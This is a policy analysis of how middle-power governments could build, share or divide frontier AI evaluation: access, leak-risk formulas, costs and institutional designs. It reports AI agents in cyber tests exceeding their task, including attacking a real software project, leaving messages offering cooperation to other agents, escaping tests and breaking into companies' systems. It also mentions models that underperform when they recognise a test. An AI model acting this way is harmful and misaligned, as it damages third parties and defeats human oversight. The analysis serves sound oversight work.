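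Understanding a test result is of little use if nobody has decided what should follow from it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 30 legal or policy provisions that make a national authority responsible for evaluation. It also found that 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits and similar arrangements without imposing any mechanism on anyone. Most of the jurisdictions do not address what passing a test would mean. A state that has not settled this could discover a danger and have no agreed next step. Writing down in advance what a bad result would trigger costs far less than setting up an institute, and a government can do it even if it relies entirely on foreign tests.

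Komaitis reports that leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call in September 2026 for mandatory testing before release. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the call. Governments that want such a law will need people who can judge whether a company has complied, so their skill and authority could grow together.

### Countries that doubt American or British findings

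Some governments will discount a finding because of who made it. When CAISI reported a widening gap between American and Chinese models, The Decoder remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", since the private firm Artificial Analysis had found a roughly steady gap. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and published its method, so the suspicion is unproven. But a country that buys Chinese models still has good reason to want a second opinion when American officials rank them.

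Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, suggests that middle powers could act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who verify agreements. It also argues that AI will be safer if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. That may be true, but China would be unlikely to see a country making that argument as neutral. The IAEA's investigation of uranium particles in Iran is a better example to follow, because American and Russian scientists examined the evidence together. A government that doubts a finding about an open-weight model can already rerun the test itself if the first tester publishes enough detail, but with closed models it has to trust someone else's results.

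A new institute would also have to show that it was independent of the developer whose model it evaluated. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says readers should not treat the work as formal oversight. An institute in a neutral country would face the same doubts about its independence if it accepted these terms.

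Countries that want an alternative to American testing might also come under pressure. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact, from joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Its immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, but Brookings thinks the wording could also cover efforts unconnected with China. If the American and Chinese camps each built evaluators and trusted only their own, every government could find a result that suited it, and disagreements would be harder to settle even with more testing.

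## What would it cost, and what could go wrong?

Most rich countries could fund an institute, so the main problem with a new one is that it would take people from elsewhere. Eight more institutes with as many technical staff as AISI would need about 800 engineers and scientists, and AISI already pays less than the private sector. If the new institutes hired mainly from London and Washington, the world could end up with ten teams able to run the Cybench benchmark but none able to build another simulated network like The Last Ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already want AISI to protect its specialists by staying out of funding research and leading the use of AI in public services.

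Hard tests are getting expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 tasks, as many as Cybench has, would cost $2 million to $4 million. Ten institutes that each bought their own set would pay ten times as much and probably push prices up. If they shared one set, all ten would hold working attacks on real software.

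The pool of specialists can grow, though. A national institute can train people AISI cannot hire, such as a Korean engineer who wants to stay in Seoul. AISI's most sensitive work presumably requires security clearances that few foreigners can get. AISI also gives away tools that save newcomers money. Its *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes one that stops testing where the estimate is precise enough and continues where it is uncertain. But tools do not replace the experienced people who teach everyone else in an institute's first years. The scarcity of specialists is a good reason not to open many full institutes at once, but a much weaker reason not to start small teams that grow slowly.

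### The chance of a leak

In April 2026 a few people in a private online chat group used Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had offered it to only about 50 organisations. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the group located the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company. They apparently did not use the model for hacking. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people probably had legitimate access and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

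*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) applies the same reasoning to governments. A stolen method for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities could help the people it was meant to guard against, and a rival could use leaked test results to decide which research to pursue.

A simple formula shows how the risk grows. Suppose each site has a probability *q* of a serious leak in a year. It gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *q*, and if the sites are independent, all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

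1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at 2%, two sites give 1 − 0.98² = 4% and ten sites give 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> = 18%.

| Yearly chance of a leak at each site | Two sites | Five sites | Ten sites | Ten sites over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative because nobody has published a real value for *q*. Ten sites are as safe as two only if each is about five times less likely to leak, but new institutes would probably start out less secure than the established ones. If the two existing sites each had a 2% risk of a leak and the eight new ones each had a 5% risk, the chance of at least one leak would be about 36%.

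The formula overstates the added danger where many outsiders already use a model. If 40 partner companies each had a 2% chance of leaking access to Mythos Preview, the chance of at least one leak would be 55% before any institute joined, and adding ten institutes with the same 2% chance would raise it to 64%. The added danger depends more on whether an institute holds something the partners do not, such as a version of the model that never refuses, or notes on how to get past its safeguards.

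It also matters whether anyone can undo the leak. RUSI recounts that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Nobody could take back the leaked copies. In the Mythos Preview case, as far as anyone has reported, the weights did not leak, so Anthropic could still cut off the intruders.

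The most important protection is therefore to test through an interface while the weights stay with the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds measures other industries already use: accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each tester needs, and logs of who did what. Expiring accounts would address one of RUSI's seven categories of risk, in which a tester's access outlasts the contract and somebody else finds it. RUSI's study, which Google funded, covers only private evaluators, but a government office with a developer's login faces the same problem.

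These protections limit how deeply evaluators can test a model. Black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, is enough for many hacking tests, especially if the developer turns off refusals. But Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they can also examine the model's internal activity or retrain it. Such access would help most with a model that recognises tests and underperforms on them, because its answers are a poor guide to what it can do.

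A developer can compromise by letting testers retrain the model or inspect parts of it through a special interface, without handing over the weights. Even this reveals some information, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to each word. Sealed hardware can keep each side's secrets from the other, but it is still too slow and awkward for large models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements also do little to protect the tester's secrets, so an institute that tests on the developer's machines may reveal its private tasks to the company it is checking.

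### When agents under test attack real people

A test can also cause harm while it is running. On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed a hacking exercise whose worst episode was Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. They had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it.

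In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The software project's maintainer rejected the malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI admits that in several cases only an alert person prevented real harm.

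AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs the instructions were wrong, and the agent concluded that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic the following Tuesday morning. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

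AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened limits on what agents can reach on the internet, added live monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their surroundings. Several of its teams had worked on these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI could now resume most of its testing.

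An institute with ten engineers would have struggled at each of these stages. It might have had no security team to notice the traffic, and nobody free to read 122 long records while others rebuilt the test environment. Before such an institute gives a capable agent any route to the internet, it needs live monitoring, somebody on duty at weekends who can stop a run, and a working relationship with its national cyber agency. Without these, it should keep its tests offline, even though they will be less realistic.

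Experience does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face earlier in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the problem to a misconfigured environment that an outside firm supplied. Each additional site that runs such tests is another place where this can happen, and the leak formula applies here too.

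New institutes can at least start with good containment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes free software for running agents in isolated environments. If every country used it, though, a flaw that let a model escape in one country could let models escape in all of them.

The incident is also an argument against concentrating evaluation capacity, since one institute's accident interrupted most of the non-American testing of unreleased models' hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI tested the model that week but presumably left out the most dangerous cyber tests, which a second institute with the same capacity could have run.

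### Weak testers and easy testers

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test can only establish a lower limit on a model's ability. A poorly equipped institute will therefore tend to find no dangerous abilities, and a minister who receives that result may stop worrying. Some tests now take hundreds of millions of tokens to do properly.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A strong institute misses 20% of dangerous models and a weak one misses 70%, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean result from the strong institute, the chance of danger falls to

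0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

After a clean result from the weak institute it is still 7.2%. That result should hardly change anyone's mind, so the harm comes from treating it as if it came from the strong institute. Institutes can reduce that risk by publishing their token budgets, the kinds of tasks they used and the hours their staff spent, but officials still have to know what this information means. WHO grades medicines regulators partly for this reason, but nobody grades AI institutes.

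A company might also prefer a weak institute. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, testers have to stay on the companies' "good side". With ten institutes to choose from, a developer could give early access to the most lenient and quote its findings. Thurnherr similarly worries that developers could move to whichever country has the weakest standards. PIP, which needed only one European body to certify its breast implants, is a partial precedent.

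There is no well-documented case of an AI developer replacing a strict government tester with an easier one. Developers have had little reason to, since hardly any government makes a release depend on a tester's verdict. If the account given in the House of Lords is right, Anthropic released Fable 5 after AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards, so it did not need a more lenient opinion. Developers seeking out lenient testers would become a problem if a clean result gained legal or commercial value, for example with insurers or government buyers. A government could then choose the tester itself, as the EU's AI Office can, or require companies to disclose every outside test.

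### Repeated requests and conflicting standards

Developers have to set up secure accounts for outside testers, answer their technical questions and monitor what they do with the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that few of the developers' staff have experience of this, and those who do may lack the time. Time before a release is also short. AISI and the private tester Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A company that allows a week for outside testing will not allow ten weeks for ten institutes, so the institutes would probably have to test at the same time and compete for the same engineers' attention.

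Conflicting rules would be a bigger problem than repetition. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, warns that companies could face a patchwork of national standards. It lists overlapping efforts that include a G7 project led by Japan, the EU's AI Act, a classified American testing process that began in June, principles from a United Nations panel, and new institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. Thurnherr argues that reconciling different institutes' expectations takes companies' time away from making models safer.

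This objection confuses the number of institutes with their legal authority. An institute without legal powers can ask for a test but cannot make a company build its model differently, so a company could decline the requests of ten such institutes. Conflicts come from legal authority, regardless of how many institutes exist. A company could already face a serious conflict if Washington barred foreigners from a model, as it did in June, while the EU's AI Office demanded access under the powers it gained in August.

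Common procedures would reduce the repetition. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies and evaluators follow shared standards, so they don't have to negotiate terms each time, and that each company appoint one person to handle outside testers. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed working out common practices with developers and bodies such as CAISSI, and stressed that it was not trying to impose requirements.

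Institutes could avoid the research "monoculture" that Thurnherr warns of by standardising contracts and security rules but keeping their own evaluation tasks. Companies would still save most of the administrative work.

### Leicht's case for working on deployment

The policy writer Anton Leicht objects more broadly, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, that safety advocates try to use countries without frontier developers to change what American and Chinese companies build, and that this hardly works. The main attempt is the EU's AI Act, which he doubts Brussels will enforce once it becomes a real burden, because a developer can ask the American government for help. He also thinks the attempt does damage, because Americans come to see AI safety as a foreign import and governments elsewhere lose patience with advisers who would use their country's limited bargaining power for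 a global cause.

Skilled people and money are scarce, so Leicht would use them on problems these countries can affect. Criminals may target rich populations whose governments have prepared badly, which makes defences against misuse urgent. Jobs and tax revenue may move to American companies, and a smaller country has fewer ways to get them back. Leicht is writing for advocates and says little about state evaluators, but his reasoning also applies to them. A country that cannot change a model may gain little from learning, a week before release, what the model can do.

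September 2026 supports him, since even Britain, with the best-equipped institute outside the United States, could only lobby when it lost access.

But testing has changed American models without any law. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. "Develop" is probably too strong, given how little models of that period helped the beginners in Boston, but OpenAI still wanted to know about these flaws. Britain offered help rather than pressure. Few countries could do the same on biology, and AISI's early start and Britain's intelligence ties are hard to copy. OpenAI might also listen to a country that found weaknesses in languages its own testers do not speak.

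A better reply is that Leicht's own programme needs evaluators. A government that wants to protect its hospitals and banks has to know which attacks will soon be cheap to carry out, and it can learn much of this by testing open-weight models, which requires no leverage over anyone. It also needs people who can check the AI systems its agencies buy. His argument mostly counts against seeking early access to closed models. He also accepts that a country in a stronger economic position might regain some influence over how companies develop AI.

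### Leaving the work where it is

A government persuaded by these objections could reasonably build no evaluation capacity of its own and rely on AISI, CAISI, independent organisations and the developers' own tests. METR specialises in what models can do on their own, Apollo Research in whether they deceive people, and Irregular in hacking. Developers know their own models best and can test them for months.

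Developers can also test a model while they are still training it, which may be when testing matters most. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or in the company's internal tests, long before any customer uses it. If he is right, the most useful testing will happen inside companies at the stage when they are least likely to admit many foreign governments. A country that spent years building a team for pre-release tests might find that those tests come too late.

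This option leaves companies in control of the checks on them. Chan attributes short testing periods, limited access and even the shortage of good benchmarks to companies granting access voluntarily. RUSI notes that commercial pressure can leave even well-intentioned developers with blind spots. Private testers also generally lack classified knowledge of threats. They work in the same two countries as the leading state testers, with METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London, so the US government could ask a developer to withhold models from a British firm as easily as from AISI.

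Even generous access does not guarantee useful findings (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026), and a government with no evaluators would have trouble telling when the findings were poor. Since the American institute stopped publishing assessments of particular models, countries that rely on other governments' evaluations have mostly relied on AISI, which could not run its riskiest cyber tests for about two months.

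## How could the work be divided between countries?

A government can get a second opinion on frontier models without building its own copy of AISI. Countries could divide the tests by subject or language, have two national teams test each model, put specialists from several countries in one building, or check the work of a few strong institutes. These designs differ most in how many teams get deep access to an unreleased model, such as access to a version that never refuses requests. Each extra team may catch a danger that the others missed, but it is also another possible source of leaks.

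### How many teams should have deep access?

The formula for missed dangers and the formula for leaks can be added together. Suppose companies release one dangerous model a year, and missing the danger does *K* times as much harm as a serious leak. With *n* institutes, the expected harm in a year, counting one leak as one unit, is

*K* × (*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>) + 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

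As before, *p* is the chance that one institute misses the danger, *b* is the share of those errors that all institutes make together, and *q* is each institute's yearly chance of a leak. If *p* = 20%, *b* = 50%, *q* = 2% and *K* = 1, so that a leak does as much harm as a missed danger, the expected harm is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 with one institute, 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 with two, and 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 with three. With ten it is 0.28, which is worse than with one. The second institute cuts the chance of missing the danger by nine percentage points and adds two points of leak risk. The third adds about two more points of leak risk but cuts the chance of missing the danger by less than one point.

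The best number changes only slightly with the assumptions. In the table, the lower figure in each range applies if half of all errors are shared, and the higher figure applies if none are.

| Yearly chance of a leak at each institute | A leak is ten times worse than a missed danger | They are equally bad | A missed danger is ten times worse than a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
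| 2% | 1 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 3–4 |

The right-hand column probably fits a test in which the developer keeps the weights and can cut off an intruder, and the left-hand column one in which the institute holds the weights. But a missed danger only counts as harm if somebody would have acted on the warning, and most countries haven't decided what should happen after a bad result, which moves every estimate toward the left-hand column.

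The formula also leaves out money, false alarms and the shortage of specialists, which favour fewer institutes, and politics, which favours more. If each government independently had a 10% chance each year of closing or silencing its institute, then under the first set of assumptions a third institute would cut the chance of a missed danger from 13.5% to 10.7%. That 2.8-point reduction is larger than the two points of leak risk the institute adds, so the best number rises from two to three. A third institute would not help against a decision like Washington's in September, which could shut out every foreign institute at once.

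Countries that only read and check results are much safer to add than full institutes. They would receive the methods, the scores and the records of what the model did, but not the model or instructions for getting round its safeguards. If two institutes each have a 2% chance of a leak per year and eight reading countries each have a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 4.7% a year, compared with 18% for ten full institutes. Reading the records can also catch errors that rerunning the tests misses. Testers have found broken hacking tasks this way. If the eight readers caught a quarter of the mistakes that both institutes shared, missed dangers would fall from 11% to 8.5%, while eight more institutes rerunning the same kind of test could not get below 10%. The 0.1% and the quarter are guesses, but the readers would have to be very careless or catch very few mistakes to reverse the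 comparison.

### One new model under each design

Suppose an American company tells evaluators that it will launch a new closed model in two weeks. That is generous by recent standards.

If two or three strong institutes do all the testing, the company deals only with them. They test in the first week, tell the company what to fix, and brief their own ministers before the launch. This is close to what Britain and the United States set out to do. The blog index of Britain's AISI lists an April 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, followed that November and December by joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This arrangement costs little because the institutes already exist, but other governments have to wait for the published reports. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in its launch week, at the start of September 2026, and published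 a study of how the model behaves in simulated attacks on 28 September. One partner can also shut out the other, so a third strong institute in another country would mainly protect against one of the two no longer sharing its work.

Countries could also specialise, each testing a different subject during the same two weeks. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the possibility of dividing work by theme or geography so that each institute gets better at its own part. Britain might test for biology risks, the United States for hacking and Singapore for risks from agents, while Kenya and India test the safeguards in their languages. The language testers would need little more than a customer account with higher limits, which keeps the risk of leaks down. But each subject would have only one team. With the figures above, the chance of missing a danger in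 any one field would be 20% instead of 11%, and if a government closed its institute, the whole field would go untested.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a proposal from the University of Oxford, offers nine criteria for choosing among governments, contractors, grant-funded researchers and AI companies. The criteria are applied in two steps, which identify who is capable of the work and who is suitable for it. The same steps would work for countries. Many countries could write a hacking test, but few have both the biologists and the classified knowledge to write a good test on biological weapons.

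Two teams could evaluate each model, one as lead and one as second assessor, as in the European medicines system. The institutes would choose the teams on the first day, with at least one from outside the developer's country. The teams would share a contract and security rules, but each would choose its own tasks, agent and token budget. They would not compare findings until both had drafts, perhaps on the ninth day. They would then read each other's records, explain any differences and report to the company, which would have a few days left to fix any problems. The published finding would include any remaining disagreements.

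Six institutes could take turns in pairs, so that each had access for a third of the year. If the risk of a leak depends on total time with access, all six together would be about as risky as two permanent testers, at roughly 4% a year. Few countries could lead an evaluation today, but a newer team could be the second tester on hacking or lend an engineer to another team. If the paired teams are unequal, the weaker one may defer to the stronger when their results differ.

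Institutes usually connect to a model from their own offices, but they could instead send specialists to a joint team at one secure site, where their notes would have to stay. The company would set up one connection and answer each question once, and only one site would need guarding. The site could be near the developers, since AISI opened an office in San Francisco in 2024. But people who work together soon start making the same mistakes, so the team would have to split into two groups that worked separately until both had written their drafts. The host government could also deny other countries' staff access to the site, and staff on loan might report to their own governments first, as American newspapers suggested UN inspectors in Iraq had done.

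Regional pooling lets the company deal with one office for many countries. Euratom and ABACC show that neighbours can run a joint inspectorate when they have a treaty. The EU is the obvious candidate in AI because it already has shared staff and legal powers, and it may already have started testing models. Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, reported on 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the two American models under the AI Act. The report comes from a small French news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, the agency was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the same month that the White House asked the companies to keep new ones from Britain. A region still counts as one team in the calculation, and its members may all have learned from the same people.

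Under a treaty, an international agency would receive the company's notice, send its own testers and report to a board of states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how such an agency could grow out of the Network. National institutes would first test the next generation of models themselves and learn from this where they needed common methods. Their cooperation would build on their existing agreements with one another and come to resemble IAEA safeguards. The argument for this is that companies would benefit too, because they do not want to arrange access in many different ways, supply the same information repeatedly, or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence.

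That is a good reason for companies to prefer one agency to ten institutes, but they may well prefer two institutes to either option. There is political interest in an international agency, at least in Europe. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and adds that both the United States and China need to be on board. Without those two countries, the agency would have no right of access to the models that matter most. Even if they joined, it could take years to recruit staff, and it would miss many models in the meantime.

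A law requiring access to models would support the other designs more than compete with them. The company would have to give notice, the regulator would choose the testers, and a bad result could delay the launch. The EU's AI Office has some of these powers and may appoint outside experts, so it could in principle assign a lead team and a second team to the same model. However, such a law cannot secure access to a model that the exporting country's government has forbidden the company to sell.

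### A coalition without frontier developers

The remaining design leaves out the United States and China, which build most frontier models. The idea came up in June 2026 at a meeting of policy advisers at the British High Commission in Ottawa, a week after the American export order had taken Anthropic's models off the market. The advisers had met to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, a yearly review by more than 100 experts. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers wanted a new authority over AI companies, separate from Washington and Beijing, and that some thought Canada could lead it. The meeting's rules kept most speakers anonymous. One adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because the country lacks the necessary chips. The adviser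 saw this lack of leverage as the reason to build a coalition.

Another speaker, just back from California, said that people working on frontier models at several American companies wanted middle powers to step forward because they did not trust the US government to act in good faith. This account is second-hand, and employees do not decide who gets access. In the same week, however, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the G7 for a coalition led by the United States, according to BetaKit, and Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead one.

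With two weeks' notice of a new American model, such a coalition could make one request for access instead of a dozen. If the company refused or Washington objected, the members would have to wait for open-weight models to match its ability, which takes four to seven months for hacking. They could use that time to prepare their hospitals and banks. Leicht's general objection to efforts to influence American developers applies to this coalition too, but its members would not need anyone's permission to share the cost of testing models that anyone can download.

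Brookings similarly argues that, in AI as a whole, no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance this cooperation. Britain would bring by far the most skill, but it would be an awkward member because its privileged access also gives it more to lose than any other member.

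The table compares the designs. Its percentages use the same illustrative figures as the first calculation (*p* = 20%, *b* = 50%, *q* = 2%).

| Design | Dangers missed | Leak risk in a year | Cost | Burden on developers | If one government withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three strong institutes | 11% with two, 10% with three | 4% to 6% | Low, since two exist | Low | Reports continue from the others, if they keep access |
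| Specialisation by field or language | 20% in each field | Up to 10% with five sites | Moderate | Moderate | One field loses its only tester |
| Lead and second assessor | 11%, less if methods differ | About 4% with rotating pairs | Moderate | Low | Another institute takes its turn |
| Joint team at one site | 11% if two groups work apart, up to 20% if not | 2%, but a breach exposes everybody's work | Moderate | Lowest | Serious if it is the host |
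| Regional pooling | 20% with one region, 11% with two | 2% per region | Low for each member | Low | The other members carry on |
| International agency | 20% with one team | 2% | High, and slow to build | Low once it exists | Depends on the treaty and on who pays |
| Coalition without frontier developers | Most new closed-model dangers, for months | Very low for open-weight models | Low when shared | None for open-weight models | Little changes |
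| Access required by law | Depends on who tests | Depends on who tests | Lawyers as well as testers | Higher, but predictable | Works only for models on sale in that market |

The lead-and-second design does well in most columns. It mainly requires at least three or four institutes good enough to take a turn. It combines easily with a wider group of countries that read the results, though this depends on what the testers are willing to share.

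### What to share, and with whom

In 2025, when the Network was a few months old, Thurnherr proposed rules for sharing information that would build trust, skill or agreement among the institutes. Under these rules, the British and American institutes would check whether the information came from a company, whether sharing it could lose them a company's trust, and whether a leak could help somebody build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. If none of these concerns applied, they would share the information with the whole Network by default. If any clearly applied, they would keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide uncertain cases individually.

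Countries can easily share evaluation standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about how to run an institute. It is uncertain whether they can share forecasts, early research, detailed elicitation methods, and test results once a model is on the market. Sharing is restricted for model access, reports of break-ins at AI companies, and the results of pre-deployment tests before the model launches.

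Under these rules, a country that relied on AISI would learn of a danger on launch day at the earliest, the same day as the people who might exploit it. Thurnherr's reasons for the rules are sound, since a company might stop cooperating if its unreleased results reached a competitor. But a government defending its hospitals rarely needs the results, only a two-line warning that a model able to break into weakly defended networks will be released next week. Testers could ask developers to agree to such warnings in advance, in the contract that grants access. Thurnherr also expects the rules to change if institutes gain the power to compel companies, and a legal right to access would remove much of the reason for keeping early results from allies.

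*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by Canada's institute on the website of the country's innovation department (ISED), separates three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to repeat an attack. Trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it. For a set of weapons questions too dangerous to publish, the institute suggests describing how the questions were written and checked, perhaps with a few invented examples.

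Canada's institute would let testers send details of successful jailbreaks securely to members of the Network, whereas Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. Thurnherr's caution seems wiser while the Network's ten members have such different levels of security. A country reading the results can use the scores and edited records to check a claim that safeguards failed, without seeing the prompt that broke them.

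The Canadian advice also suggests that a country relying on other countries' evaluations should insist on seeing confidence intervals. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another that scores 87 may be no better. Officials who see only the scores might rank the models, or might think that two institutes disagree when they do not. The Canadian institute also asks evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer, and recommends holding back a large part of any test set, because a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. If several institutes each keep their own hidden questions, their mistakes will have less in common.

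### Testing with little money or time

A country that reads other people's results will still want to run some tests of its own. France's institute, INESIA, advised such evaluators to start from the decision the tests will inform and to begin with light testing. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA also advised them to establish who will make that decision and which results would change the next step, and to state the evaluation's limits plainly in the final report.

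A test is worth paying for only if some result would change the next step, which rules out more work than it may seem to. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could attack hospitals, and will warn them whenever that chance is above 5%. A clean result from a weak institute would lower the estimate only to 7.2%, as in the earlier example, so the warning would go out whatever the test found and the money would be wasted. A clean result from a strong institute would lower it to 2.2%, and the minister would not send the warning. A poor country whose own test would not change the decision should read AISI's report and spend its budget on something AISI cannot do, such as testing whether the model's safeguards hold in the local language.

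Small teams are the most likely to miss a dangerous ability when they use light tests. An institute that tests further only when a light test finds something will stop too early on models whose abilities it has failed to elicit properly. It could reduce this problem by first trying the light test on a model whose abilities a stronger institute has already measured.

### What governments and institutes have taken up

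So far governments have mostly agreed to exchange knowledge. Britain's AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on best practices and share research findings. Canada and Australia have a memorandum on exchanging methods, tools and evaluations, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced before Australia's institute opened. These two countries come closest to the middle-power coalition in practice, though both also cooperate closely with Britain. Canada's institute has a C$1 million partnership with AISI to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, and a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, which gives it a domestic company to practise with.

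The tools for reading and repeating tests have spread furthest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain with helping to set up many of the AISI-like bodies that now exist in ten other countries. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the system it runs its evaluations on, with links to the public code. AISI describes the playbook's five layers as a model for other organisations "building their own AISI". The playbook should save a new institute months of engineering, but more institutes would then share software and perhaps its faults. France is also funding methods that may differ from AISI's. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria, the national institute for computing research, has started a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI.

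Specialisation has begun, but so far only in written work. For the July meeting in Seoul, Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about disclosure, France about priorities and the EU's AI Office about the risks a test should address. AISI's programme on technical practice, published on 12 October, is wider, setting out the problems that AISI expects frontier developers to face and the practices they most urgently need. Common practices of that kind could include a standard way for developers to admit a second testing team, which would remove much of the burden they complain of. As far as is publicly known, no group of governments has yet had one country's institute lead the testing of a new closed model and another's check its work before release, although Britain and the United States came close with Claude and o1 in 2024.
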